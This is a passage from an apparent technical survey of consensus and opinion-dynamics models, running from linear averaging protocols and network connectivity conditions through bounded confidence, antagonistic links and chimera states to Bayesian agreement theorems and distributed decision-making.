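where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$. The inequality holds because the numbers in $\delta$ add up to zero, which rules out the pattern with eigenvalue 0 and leaves $\lambda_2$ as the slowest possible rate. Disagreement therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_2 t}$. In discrete time the slowest factor is $1 - \varepsilon\lambda_2$, provided the step is small enough. Olfati-Saber and Murray, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), established this connection between $\lambda_2$, known as the algebraic connectivity of the network, and the speed of agreement.

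The quantity $\delta^T L \delta$ is the sum, over all links, of the weight times the squared difference between the two linked agents. It can be small even when the group disagrees widely. In a long line, for example, the numbers may rise so gradually from one end to the other that each agent nearly matches its neighbours and hardly moves. With a step of 0.25, three agents in a line need about 24 rounds to cut their disagreement by a factor of 1,000, but 100 agents in a line may need about 28,000.

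A few well-placed links speed up agreement a great deal. Linking agents 1 and 3 in the small example raises $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 3, and all disagreement then shrinks to 0.25 of its previous size each round. Olfati-Saber and colleagues compared two networks of 100 agents with 300 links each. One had links only between nearby agents, and the other had some long-distance links created by random rewiring. The rewired network reached agreement about 22 times faster. The network with only nearby links needed 1,000 links to come close to that speed.

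### What the network must look like

With fixed two-way links, the agents reach agreement from every set of starting values if and only if the network is connected, meaning that a chain of links joins any two agents. If the links are one-way instead, agreement requires a spanning tree, according to *A Survey of Consensus Problems in Multi-agent Coordination* (Ren, Beard and Atkins, 2005). A spanning tree exists when information from at least one agent can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

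The agreed value is a weighted average of the starting numbers of the agents that can reach everyone. If agent 1 in the line stops listening but agent 2 still listens to it, the whole group ends at 0, because agent 1 is now the only one that can reach everyone. If agents 1 and 3 both stop listening, there is no spanning tree, and agent 2 ends at 4.5, between two neighbours whose values never change.

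The agents reach the plain average only if the network is also balanced, meaning that the total weight each agent gives to others equals the total weight that others give to it. If agent 1 doubles the weight it gives to agent 2 and nothing else changes, agent 1 moves towards the others faster than they move towards it. Its starting number then counts half as much as each of theirs, and the group agrees on 4.8 instead of 4.

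Convergence also depends on the step size. Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove convergence for steps below $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest total weight that any agent gives to its neighbours. Two linked agents with a weight of 1 and a step of 1 would swap numbers every round instead of converging.

Delays can have a similar effect, because an agent that reacts to an old difference may overshoot. Olfati-Saber and Murray considered a continuous-time protocol in which each agent compares its own number with its neighbours' numbers as they all stood a time $\tau$ earlier. For a connected network with two-way links, the agents reach the average if and only if

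$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_n},$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the largest eigenvalue of $L$. The three agents in a line can tolerate a delay of about 0.52 time units. A hub with 100 neighbours lowers the limit to about 0.016, so a link pattern that spreads information quickly can also make the network fragile.

This limit disappears if only the neighbours' numbers arrive late and each agent uses its own current number. Moreau's *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms* (2004) proves that the agents then reach agreement however long the fixed delay is. (For protocols that run in rounds, *Stability of leaderless multi-agent systems. Extension of a result by Moreau* allows any bounded delays.) But the agents may no longer agree on the average. If the three agents have held the values 0, 3 and 9 and their messages take two time units, they agree on about 3.82, because the delay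 gives more influence to the agent in the middle.

### Links that come and go

Moving robots and animals keep gaining and losing neighbours. In a model of flocking by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, particles travel across a plane at the same speed, and each repeatedly adopts the average heading of itself and all particles within a certain distance. Simulations showed the particles coming to move in the same direction, but nobody had proved why they do so when their neighbours keep changing.

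Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, found a sufficient condition for agents to converge to the same heading in a version of the model without noise. They converge if time can be divided into successive intervals of bounded length such that the links that appear during each interval, taken together, connect all the agents. The network does not have to be connected at any single moment. An agent that starts too far away to ever have neighbours may not converge to the same heading as the rest. If one agent keeps a fixed heading and the others are linked to it often enough, directly or through one another, they all converge to its heading.

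Suppose the three agents in a line have only the link between agents 1 and 2 active in odd rounds, and only the link between agents 2 and 3 in even rounds. In each round, the two linked agents both adopt the average of their values. Starting from 0, 3 and 9, the values become 1.5, 1.5 and 9 after the first round, and 1.5, 5.25 and 5.25 after the second. From then on, the gap between the highest and lowest values halves every round, and the values converge to 4 even though no single round connects all three agents.

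For one-way links, Moreau's preprint *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems*, whose results appeared in a journal in 2005, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for agreement at a speed that does not depend on the starting time. In every period of some fixed length, information from at least one agent must be able to reach all the others. With two-way links, the agents reach agreement as long as the links that keep recurring connect everyone, however long the gaps between them.

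Moreau uses three agents to show why one-way links need the time limit. They start at 0, 1 and 1. Agents 1 and 2 first average their numbers, which leaves the group at 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Agent 2 then listens to agent 3 for one round, which brings its number closer to agent 3's, before the two average their numbers. Agent 2 keeps alternating between agents 1 and 3 and listens for one round longer on each visit, so each averaging moves the agent it visits less than the one before. The gap between agents 1 and 3 shrinks from 0.5 by ever smaller amounts and never falls below about 0.29. If agent 2 skips the listening and only takes part in the two-way exchanges, all three agents agree, so additional communication can prevent agreement.

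### Values that can be averaged

Moreau's proof requires that an agent whose number differs from those of its neighbours moves to a point strictly between them, whether or not it uses the linear formula. The lowest number in the group can then never fall, and the highest can never rise. With enough communication, the range between them shrinks to a single point. When each agent has several numbers, such as coordinates in space, the convex hull replaces the range. This is the smallest set that contains all the agents' positions and the straight line between any two of its points.

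This argument fails if the values don't lie in a space where averages make sense. Headings of 10° and 350° are 20° apart, but their numerical average is 180°, which is nearly opposite to both. Jadbabaie and colleagues treat headings as ordinary numbers, so two agents in their model with these headings could agree on 180°.

*Synchronization on the circle* (Sarlette and Sepulchre, 2009) studies a more sensible rule, in which each agent averages headings as arrows in the plane and takes the direction of the result. This handles 10° and 350° correctly, but two opposite arrows of equal weight cancel out and leave no direction. Under the usual network conditions, agreement is certain only if all the headings start within a semicircle. Some networks, including those that link every agent to every other, reach agreement from almost any start, while others can settle into lasting disagreement.

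Researchers are still studying when agents reach agreement on other curved surfaces. *A necessary and sufficient condition for discrete-time consensus on star boundaries* (Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2026) covers spheres and many less regular shapes, and allows one-way links. It gives an exact condition on the starting positions for agreement, and proves that whenever the agents reach agreement, they approach it at least exponentially fast. All of the paper's simulations with random settings ended in agreement.

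Policies that assign probabilities to actions can be averaged, but the average may be a poor policy because the protocol doesn't take performance into account. Suppose that in the 3-by-3 game one player always chooses action 1 and the other always chooses action 2. If they average their probabilities until they agree, each will independently choose either action with probability 1/2. Their expected return rises from −2 to 0, but they would earn 2 if one adopted the other's original policy.

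### Agreement without an objective

In one sense, the agents in a consensus protocol do share an objective. When links are two-way, the protocol is the same as gradient descent, the method of repeatedly moving in the direction that reduces a cost fastest, on the function

$$\varphi(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{T} L\,x = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{links}} a_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2.$$

But this cost measures only disagreement, so it is zero whenever all the numbers are equal, whether they equal 4, 1 or a million. Jadbabaie and colleagues studied a kind of alignment that Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe as agreement "without computing any objective functions".

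An engineer may still choose the protocol because its result serves a purpose. Suppose 0, 3 and 9 are three measurements of the same temperature and the goal is to minimise the sum of squared errors. The best estimate is the average, 4, which is what the agents find. If the goal is instead to minimise the sum of absolute errors, the best estimate is the middle measurement, 3, but agents that run the same protocol will still agree on 4. To get the right answer for the new goal, the engineer has to change the protocol. (One way to build a goal into the process is to have agents alternate between averaging and gradient steps on costs of their own.)

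Even with the rule fixed, the result depends on which agents are linked at each step. Under the flocking rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues, each agent takes the plain average of its own number and its neighbours'. Three agents linked in a line and starting at 0, 3 and 9 agree on about 3.86 if both links are always active, but on 4 if the links alternate. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that when a network changes over time, the group's final value cannot be predicted beyond lying within the starting range.

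The theorems also assume that the agents follow compatible rules, that their numbers refer to the same quantity in the same units, and that they report those numbers honestly. Agents that may fail or lie need fault-tolerant protocols. A designer usually arranges these shared conditions beforehand. Agents that had to choose a protocol themselves would first face the same problem as players choosing between two conventions.

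Consensus theory is therefore weak support for the claim that agents with the same goal and the same data reach the same solution. If such agents all compute the same number from their data, they already agree and the protocol changes nothing. If they compute different numbers, for instance because they learned different conventions, the messages bring them together. Without links, $L$ is zero, and three agents that start at 0, 3 and 9 stay there however long they run the protocol. Two groups that never communicate can each agree internally, one on 4 and the other on 1.

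## How identical rules can leave a group divided

Some groups never agree even though their members keep communicating. The consensus theorems assume that each agent keeps moving towards its neighbours' current values until no difference is left, and that the links between agents keep recurring. If a rule departs from any of these assumptions, a group may settle into lasting disagreement even though every agent follows the same rule. Researchers have studied several such departures, many of them as models of how people form opinions.

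### Attachment to a starting view

In the model of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, each agent keeps giving some weight to the opinion it started with:

$$x_i(k+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k) + \theta_i\,x_i(0).$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ that an agent gives to current opinions add up to 1, and its stubbornness $\theta_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The linear protocol has no separate term for initial opinions.

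Suppose two agents start with opinions 0 and 1, and in each round each agent averages its own starting opinion with the other's current opinion. After one round both are at 0.5, but the next round moves them to 0.25 and 0.75 because their starting opinions still count for half. They eventually settle at 1/3 and 2/3. If both agents have stubbornness $\theta$, the weight each gives its starting opinion, the final gap is $\theta/(2-\theta)$, so even a stubbornness of 0.1 preserves about 5 per cent of the original difference.

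For larger groups, Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, give the final opinions as

$$x(\infty) = \bigl(I - (I-\Theta)W\bigr)^{-1}\Theta\,x(0),$$

where $W$ contains the weights and $\Theta$ has the stubbornness values on its diagonal. This holds if everyone is at least slightly stubborn and information from each agent can reach all the others. To see when the group agrees, suppose that everyone ends at the same value $c$. The rule then requires $c = (1-\theta_i)c + \theta_i x_i(0)$, so every stubborn agent must have started at $c$. Two stubborn agents with different starting views are therefore enough to rule out consensus.

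In the two-agent example, the final opinions minimise a single cost, $(x_1 - x_2)^2 + x_1^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2$, so two agents that both had this cost as their objective would still end up a third apart. The gap therefore does not require different goals, though one could say these agents have them, since each stays close to its own starting opinion.

This model has better experimental support than most. In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016), 30 groups of four students discussed 15 questions about how confident one should be of success before taking a risk. The students recorded their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after each discussion, and then each divided 100 units of influence between themselves and the other members. The model used only the starting opinions and these weights, with no fitting, and its predictions had a correlation of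 0.87 with the actual final opinions. The correlation was 0.81 for changes of opinion, which are harder to predict because people who barely move no longer raise the score. However, the students reported the weights after they knew how far their opinions had moved, which may have made the predictions look better than they were.

According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Bullo regard this as the only such model tested in a sustained series of experiments on people. The method suits small groups, whose members can judge who influenced them. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020) points out that it does not work for large groups or online networks.

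This kind of disagreement can fade if the group meets again and each agent takes its latest opinion as its new starting view. The two agents would end their second discussion at 4/9 and 5/9, and each further discussion would divide the gap by three. Bernardo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations*, modelled the 295 meetings that led to the Paris Agreement on climate change in this way, and the simulated countries reached agreement over a similar period to the real ones. But nobody had measured the countries' opinions, and the researchers counted a country as stubborn at a meeting if the minutes showed it putting forward motions. The result shows that repeated meetings could have produced the agreement in this way, but it is only weak evidence that they did.

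More meetings do not help if some agents stop compromising. In the version that Wang and colleagues study, the agents vote after each discussion, and the median opinion wins. Any agent whose opinion is more than a set distance from the result keeps its opinion unchanged in the next discussion. If three agents start at 0, 0.5 and 1 and the set distance is 0.4, the outer two never move and the middle one stays at 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the group reaches consensus if the set distance is at least half the initial range of opinions, or 0.5 in this example.

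### Listening only to similar opinions

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied bounded confidence, in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own. In each round, every agent adopts the average of its own opinion and all others that differ from it by less than a fixed distance, which we can set to 1.

Suppose six agents start at 0, 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 2.7. Neighbouring values are never more than 0.9 apart, so a chain of links connects the whole group. The agent at 0.9 averages its own opinion with 0, 0 and 1.8, and moves down to 0.675. By the same rule, the agent at 1.8 moves up to 2.025. These two are now 1.35 apart, too far to influence each other, so the only link between the two halves is gone. One round later, three agents are at 0.425 and three are at 2.275, and they stay there. If the six agents had kept their original links, they would all have converged to 1.35.

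Under this rule, the agents' movements therefore determine which links survive, so links are no longer assumed to keep recurring whatever the agents' values are. Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity (Extended version)*, prove that the agents stop moving after a finite number of rounds, and that any two of them then either agree exactly or are at least 1 apart. Once a gap of 1 or more opens between neighbouring opinions, it never closes.

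Such a gap is enough to divide a group permanently, but it is hard to predict from the starting opinions whether one will form. In simulations with many evenly spaced opinions, Blondel and colleagues found that the group split only if the initial range was more than about 5.1. Wider ranges produced clusters that were usually slightly more than 2 apart, about twice the distance at which agents stop listening. The paper proves lower bounds on the distance between stable clusters, meaning those that adding one agent cannot disrupt, but does not explain the exact spacing.

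Engineers who want robots to gather in one place avoid this problem. Blondel and colleagues describe algorithms in which robots within range of each other always stay within range after they move, so a connected group never breaks up.

There is less evidence that people follow the rule. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* notes that the cut-off distance is abstract and subjective, and so hard to control in an experiment. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports two experiments in which people communicated by computer. Its strongest finding was that people shifted their opinions more when the other opinion was further from their own. This counts against a model in which influence drops to zero beyond some distance, although a cut-off could still exist at distances greater than those tested.

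### Negative links

In the linear protocol, an agent may ignore a neighbour but never moves away from it. Altafini (2013), in *Consensus problems on networks with antagonistic interactions*, drops this restriction by allowing negative weights:

$$\dot{x}_i = -\sum_j |a_{ij}|\,\bigl(x_i - \operatorname{sgn}(a_{ij})\,x_j\bigr).$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}(a_{ij})$ is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. An agent moves towards a friend's value and towards the negative of an opponent's value.

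Two agents with a negative link of weight 1 start at 3 and 1. Both change at the rate $-(x_1 + x_2)$, so the difference between them stays at 2. Their values fall until they add up to zero, at 1 and −1.

In a larger network with two-way links, lasting division requires structural balance, meaning that the agents fall into two camps with only positive links inside each camp and only negative links between them. If we reverse the sign of every value in one camp, the rule becomes the ordinary consensus protocol, and the agents converge to the average of these adjusted values. Restoring the original signs gives the two camps opposite values. The camps can split even if all agents start with the same value. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share a positive link, both have negative links to agent 3, and all three start at 1. The adjusted average is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, so agents 1 and 2 end at 1/3 and agent 3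 ends at −1/3.

If all three agents are opponents of one another, they can't be divided into such camps, and Altafini proves that all the agents then converge to 0. A balanced network also converges to 0 if the adjusted average is 0, as when two opponents both start at 2.

Like the linear protocol, the rule reduces a common cost when links are two-way. For the two opponents, this cost is proportional to $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, which is zero whenever their values are opposite. An objective shared by all the agents can therefore favour division.

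*Dynamics of Opinion Forming in Structurally Balanced Social Networks* (Altafini, 2012) mentions two-party politics and the alliances before the First World War as examples of structural balance. These examples show that people and countries sometimes form two hostile camps, but not that their opinions change according to this rule. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* tested more directly whether people move away from another person's opinion, a central assumption, and found no such movement, even when the researchers had led participants to dislike that person. Negative links are therefore easier to defend in engineered systems, where a designer can program them.

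### When the undecided state is unstable

Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, also allow negative influence, but limit how strong any influence can become. A simple version for two options is

$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + u \tanh\Bigl(\sum_k \gamma_{ik}\,x_k\Bigr).$$

Agent $i$ favours the first option when $x_i$ is positive, favours the second when it is negative, and is undecided when it is zero. The first term pulls the agent back towards indecision. The second term is the influence of the other agents, weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. The tanh function keeps this influence between −1 and 1, and the agent's attention, $u$, then scales the result.

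When two identical agents influence each other with weight −1, the difference between them changes at the rate $(u-1)(x_1 - x_2)$ near zero, where tanh hardly changes its input. If $u$ is below 1, the difference dies out and both agents become undecided. If $u$ is above 1, any difference grows until the limit on influence stops it. With $u = 2$, agents that start at 0.01 and 0 end at about 1.92 and −1.92. If they start at the same value, they stay equal and both go to zero, but the slightest difference between them then sends them to opposite options.

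The threshold depends on the network. In this simple version it is $u^* = 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of the weight matrix with the largest real part, if $\lambda$ is real and positive. For three agents in a line with weights of −1, the threshold is about 0.71. Just above it, the two outer agents choose one option and the middle agent chooses the other.

Limited influence alone does not divide identical agents. If the two agents influence each other with weight +1 instead, they still leave the undecided state when $u$ is above 1, but they choose the same option. Bizyaeva and colleagues prove that, near the threshold, identical agents that cooperate this way always agree if every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly. Agents that compete typically disagree.

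The limit makes division possible in more networks. In one simulation, every link between the five agents was negative, which rules out structural balance. The agents converged to zero under Altafini's linear rule but split into lasting groups of two and three under the nonlinear one. Division under the nonlinear rule also persists after small changes to the agents or the network, whereas a small change to the linear rule can eliminate it.

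The paper limits influence partly because, in linear models, agents attract each other more strongly the more they disagree, which it calls paradoxical. But the experiments on disliking found a similar pattern in people. The paper's own evidence for the model consists of proofs and simulations. It suggests applications such as dividing tasks among robots, where a designer may want identical agents to make different choices.

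This model is a bigger problem than stubbornness or bounded confidence for the claim that the same goal and data lead to the same solution. In this model, two agents with the same rule, equivalent positions and almost the same starting values can end with opposite decisions. By contrast, stubborn agents that start close together also end close together, and agents with bounded confidence that all start within a distance of 1 agree after one round.

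### Chimera states

Physicists have found another kind of division among oscillators, systems such as pendulums that repeat a cycle. In a chimera state, some members of a group of identical oscillators move in step while the rest drift out of step with one another. Yoshiki Kuramoto and Dorjsuren Battogtokh reported the first example in 2002.

Abrams, Mirollo and colleagues (2008), in *Solvable model for chimera states of coupled oscillators*, studied two groups of $N$ oscillators each. Let $\theta_i$ be the phase of oscillator $i$, meaning its position in the cycle as an angle. An oscillator in the first group follows

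$$\dot{\theta}_i = \omega + \frac{\mu}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{own group}} \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i - \alpha) + \frac{\nu}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{other group}} \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i - \alpha),$$

and the rule for the second group is the same. All the oscillators have the same natural speed $\omega$, and the coupling $\mu$ within a group is stronger than the coupling $\nu$ between groups.

This model differs from the linear protocol in two ways. Its phases lie on a circle, where agreement is harder to guarantee than on a line. Its coupling also includes a phase lag $\alpha$, so an oscillator does not simply move towards the others' phases. When the lag is close to 90 degrees, the coupling mostly changes an oscillator's speed and only weakly pulls nearby phases together.

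One simulation used two groups of 1,024 oscillators, with $\mu = 0.6$, $\nu = 0.4$ and a lag of about 84 degrees. One group synchronised and the other did not. The paper's formulas give a steady chimera state at this lag when $\mu + \nu = 1$ and $\mu - \nu$ is between about 0.18 and 0.28. Just above this range, the disorder in the unsynchronised group rises and falls regularly. When the difference is large enough, the chimera disappears and all the oscillators synchronise.

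Even when a chimera state is possible, full synchrony is also stable, so the starting phases determine which occurs. Oscillators that start nearly in step stay in step. Both groups follow the same rule, so the one that synchronises in one run may drift in another. According to the review *Chimera states* (2014), the original example needed only a phase lag and coupling that was neither purely local nor equally strong between all oscillators.

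Abrams and colleagues were inspired by animals such as dolphins, which sleep with half the brain at a time. Electrical activity is highly synchronised in the sleeping half but not in the waking half. But Abrams and colleagues call their model extremely idealised, and the resemblance is not evidence that brains work this way. They also called for experiments on lasers and chemical oscillators. *Dynamics and stability of chimera states in two coupled populations of oscillators* (2019) cites later papers on chimera states in chemical oscillators and in networks of mechanical oscillators.

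## Agents that exchange tentative decisions about a common cost

In a consensus protocol, an agent moves its number towards its neighbours' numbers without considering why they hold those numbers. An agent can instead treat messages as evidence. If another agent with the same goal prefers a different decision, it has probably seen different data, and the first agent can infer what those data might be and revise its own decision. Economists and engineers have studied since the 1970s whether such agents always end up agreeing. Their work is the consensus research closest to the claim that one goal leads to one solution, because each agent has a goal and picks the best decision it can find.

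### Agreement about probabilities

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same prior, the probabilities they assign to all possible states of the world, and then learn different things. Each forms a posterior, the probability of some event given what that person has learned. Aumann proved that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

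To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for an event is $p$ and Bob's is $q$, and let $E$ be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. Alice's information divides $E$ into cases, and her posterior is $p$ in each, so the probability of the event given $E$ is also $p$. Bob's information also divides $E$ into cases, with posterior $q$ in each, so the same probability is $q$, and therefore $p = q$.

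Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In an example of Aumann's, four states are equally likely, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that the true state is 1 or 4. Alice learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior, but Bob cannot rule out state 3, in which Alice would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

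They can resolve the disagreement by talking. Alice announces 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would say the same in any state. Bob announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. Alice already knew that, so she repeats 1/2. In state 3, she would have learned the true state from Bob's announcement and said 0. Bob can therefore rule out state 3, and he changes his answer to 1/2.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement if each person's information can distinguish only finitely many cases. But for any number of rounds, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors until the last round and then agree. Two agents that keep giving the same answers may therefore still be learning from each other.

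### From probabilities to decisions

Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Asymptotic agreement in distributed estimation*, studied several agents that send one another estimates of the same random quantity. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1984), in *Convergence and Asymptotic Agreement in Distributed Decision Problems*, extended this work from estimates to decisions in general. Their agents share a prior, a cost function $c(\omega, u)$ that depends on the state of the world $\omega$ and the decision $u$, and a model of how the observations and messages arise. Only their observations differ. At step $n$, agent $i$ has information $I_i(n)$ and computes the tentative decision

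$$u_i(n) = \arg\min_u \; \mathbb{E}\left[c(\omega, u) \mid I_i(n)\right].$$

It sends this decision to some of the other agents, which take it into account when they next compute their own.

If the agents also had the same data, they would need messages to agree only if several decisions tied for best. The theorems of Tsitsiklis and Athans cover the harder case in which the data differ.

Suppose two agents estimate a number $x$, and the cost is the squared error. Their common prior for $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observes $x$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1. The best estimate from one observation is half of it, because the prior and the observation get equal weight. If agent 1 observes 2 and agent 2 observes 0, their first estimates are 1 and 0. When they exchange these estimates, agent 2 infers that agent 1 observed 2. The best estimate from both observations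 is their sum divided by 3, so agent 2 moves to 2/3. Agent 1 infers that agent 2 observed 0 and also moves to 2/3.

A consensus protocol would take the agents to 1/2, the average of their estimates. This average counts the prior twice, because each estimate includes it. Its expected squared error is 0.375, compared with 0.333 for the agents that reason about each other's data. The two methods differ even when the agents agree from the start. If both observe 2, both start with an estimate of 1, and averaging leaves them there. Agents that reason about each other's data move to 4/3, because two independent observations of 2 are stronger evidence than one.

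### When the decisions agree

All of Tsitsiklis and Athans's results require agents to keep sending messages, so that each agent can influence every other infinitely often, directly or through intermediaries. The main results also depend on the type of decision and on what the agents remember.

| Decisions and costs | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers or vectors, strictly convex cost | Agents remember everything | All agents converge to the same decision |
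| Numbers or vectors, strictly convex cost | Agents remember at least their last decision and the latest message; messages follow a fixed schedule with bounded delays | Differences between agents shrink to zero |
| Finitely many options and finitely many states | Agents send all options that tie for best | Agents agree after finitely many steps |
| Finitely many options, any number of states | Agents remember everything, and each has a unique best option in the limit | All agents settle on the same option |
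| Quadratic cost, normally distributed variables | Agents remember their own observations; messages follow a fixed schedule with bounded delays | All agents converge to the decision that pooled data would give |

In the proof for convex costs, an agent that remembers its last decision can always repeat it, so its expected cost, averaged over everything that might happen, never rises. Costs have a lower limit, so each agent's expected cost settles at some level. An agent can also copy any decision it receives, so its expected cost must settle no higher than that of any agent that keeps sending it messages. Chains of messages lead from each agent back to itself, so all the agents' expected costs must settle at the same level.

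Because the cost is strictly convex, agents with equal costs must also reach equal decisions, by much the same argument that ruled out a second optimal policy for a team. Suppose two agents' decisions stayed a fixed distance apart. The agent that receives messages from the other could choose the point halfway between the two decisions, which would cost less than the average of their costs. Its expected cost would then fall below the level at which it had settled. This is impossible, so the distance between the decisions must shrink to zero.

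In another version, the agents send their decisions to a coordinator instead of to each other. The coordinator has no data of its own and sends back a weighted average of the decisions. The agents still reach agreement under the same conditions if they treat the average as evidence about what the others know. Tsitsiklis and Athans compare the coordinator to a market in which buyers see only the average price of the last round.

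A more demanding assumption is that each agent can interpret the messages it receives. To infer what a colleague saw, an agent needs to know what the colleague had already heard, and from whom. With a fixed schedule, this means knowing the full history of who sent messages to whom. Tsitsiklis and Athans call this a strong requirement, but note that it is easy to meet if every agent broadcasts each decision to all the others.

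### Ties

When agents choose from finitely many options, there is no midpoint between two options, and the agents can disagree for ever. As more data arrive, one agent may always find option 1 slightly better and another option 2, even as both differences shrink towards zero. A single agent may also keep switching between the two. Tsitsiklis and Athans note that such disagreement or switching can persist only if the options are equally good in the limit, so it eventually has almost no effect on the common cost.

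That is reassuring only if the agents' decisions don't have to match. The cost in this model depends on the state and one decision, not on what the other agents decide. Tsitsiklis and Athans contrast this with team theory, where it matters who carries out which part of a decision. To apply their results to a team, we can treat the joint policy as the decision, so that each agent proposes a plan for everyone. In the 3-by-3 game, "both play 1" and "both play 2" tie for best. Players who send each other all the best plans will agree on these two but still won't know which to carry out. If each player sends only one plan and receives a different one, neither has a reason to switch, because the message contains no new information about the payoffs.

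A tie-breaking rule that all the agents know solves the problem, as it does for Boutilier's robots, and Tsitsiklis and Athans assume one when agents send a single decision. Agents do not get such a rule just by sharing a common cost and sending honest messages.

### Agreement without the pooled answer

Agents can agree without reaching the decision they would have made if they had pooled their data. Suppose Alice and Bob each privately toss a fair coin and want to know whether their results differ. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's result is equally likely to match it or not, so her posterior probability that the results differ is 1/2, and so is Bob's. They agree at once, their agreement is common knowledge, and they can exchange posteriors forever without learning anything. If Alice told Bob her result, he would immediately know whether it differed from his.

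Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. With probability 1, the process they construct leads two agents in a single step to the posterior they would have reached by sharing their information directly. For example, if each coin is slightly biased and lands on 1 with probability 0.51, Alice's posterior is 0.51 when she sees 0 and 0.49 when she sees 1. Her announcement then reveals her result, and one exchange is enough for both agents to learn the answer. But the agents must report exact probabilities. If they round to the nearest tenth, both say 0.5 and learn nothing.

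Agents that report decisions can get stuck much more easily. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies common-interest games and gives an example in which one answer is worth slightly more than the others. In the coin example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point if the results match and 0.9 if they differ. "Match" is then the better guess for both agents, whatever they see. It remains the better guess if the coins are slightly biased, so small changes no longer help the agents. They agree on a unique best decision and earn about 0.5 on average, although sharing their results would earn them 0.95.

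The loss grows with the amount of information the agents would need to combine. If Alice and Bob each have a random number from 0 to 99 and must name the last two digits of the sum, they agree on the slightly more valuable answer and are right one time in a hundred. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove a limit on this loss. If rewards are never negative and two agents could earn $\alpha$ by exchanging $b$ well-chosen bits, then they earn at least $\alpha / 2^{b/2}$ once they agree and no further exchange of preferred decisions could change their minds. In the two-coin example, $b$ is 2, so the agents are guaranteed half of what they could earn, which is close to what they get.

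The coins are an extreme case because neither result helps without the other. In the estimation example, by contrast, the first observation reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 1/2, and the second only from 1/2 to 1/3. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement implies accuracy when, roughly, each agent's information is less useful once the other's is known. Under that condition, two agents that nearly agree are also close to the pooled estimate, and they continue to nearly agree afterwards.

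A large group can also learn the truth. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2011), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, consider agents that each receive an independent signal about the state of the world. They show that, under general conditions, if the agents agree on their beliefs or actions, however they communicated, the probability that they have learned the true state approaches 1 as the group grows. The coin example falls outside this setting because a single toss is no evidence about whether the two results differ.

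For quadratic costs and normally distributed variables, Tsitsiklis and Athans prove that the agents reach the pooled decision, as in the estimation example. Agents that remember everything reach it in a finite number of steps, because after enough messages each can reconstruct everything relevant that the others saw. This amounts to sharing all the data indirectly. Allowing agents to forget old messages can reduce computation. In one numerical test, Tsitsiklis and Athans split 18 correlated observations among six simulated agents, which came close to the pooled estimate after about 1,150 operations, compared with 5,832 for computing it directly.

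### How much talking it takes

Agreement would mean little in practice if it took longer than sharing all the data. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that this was why real people disagree, and found the opposite. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. After at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon^2}$$

messages, their estimates differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. To agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most 1,000 messages, no matter how much each of them knows.

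The proof tracks the average square of the estimates. When Bob hears Alice's estimate, he combines it with what he already knew to form a new estimate. The average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two. As long as they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, this increase is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square cannot exceed 1, and increases this large must eventually stop.

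Alice and Bob can also use messages of only two bits. They imagine an observer who hears only their conversation, and each tells the other whether their own estimate is well above, well below or close to the observer's. The number of messages still grows only in proportion to $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$. For larger groups, Aaronson gives a bound that also grows with the number of agents and with the square of the network's diameter, the largest number of links that a message must cross between two agents.

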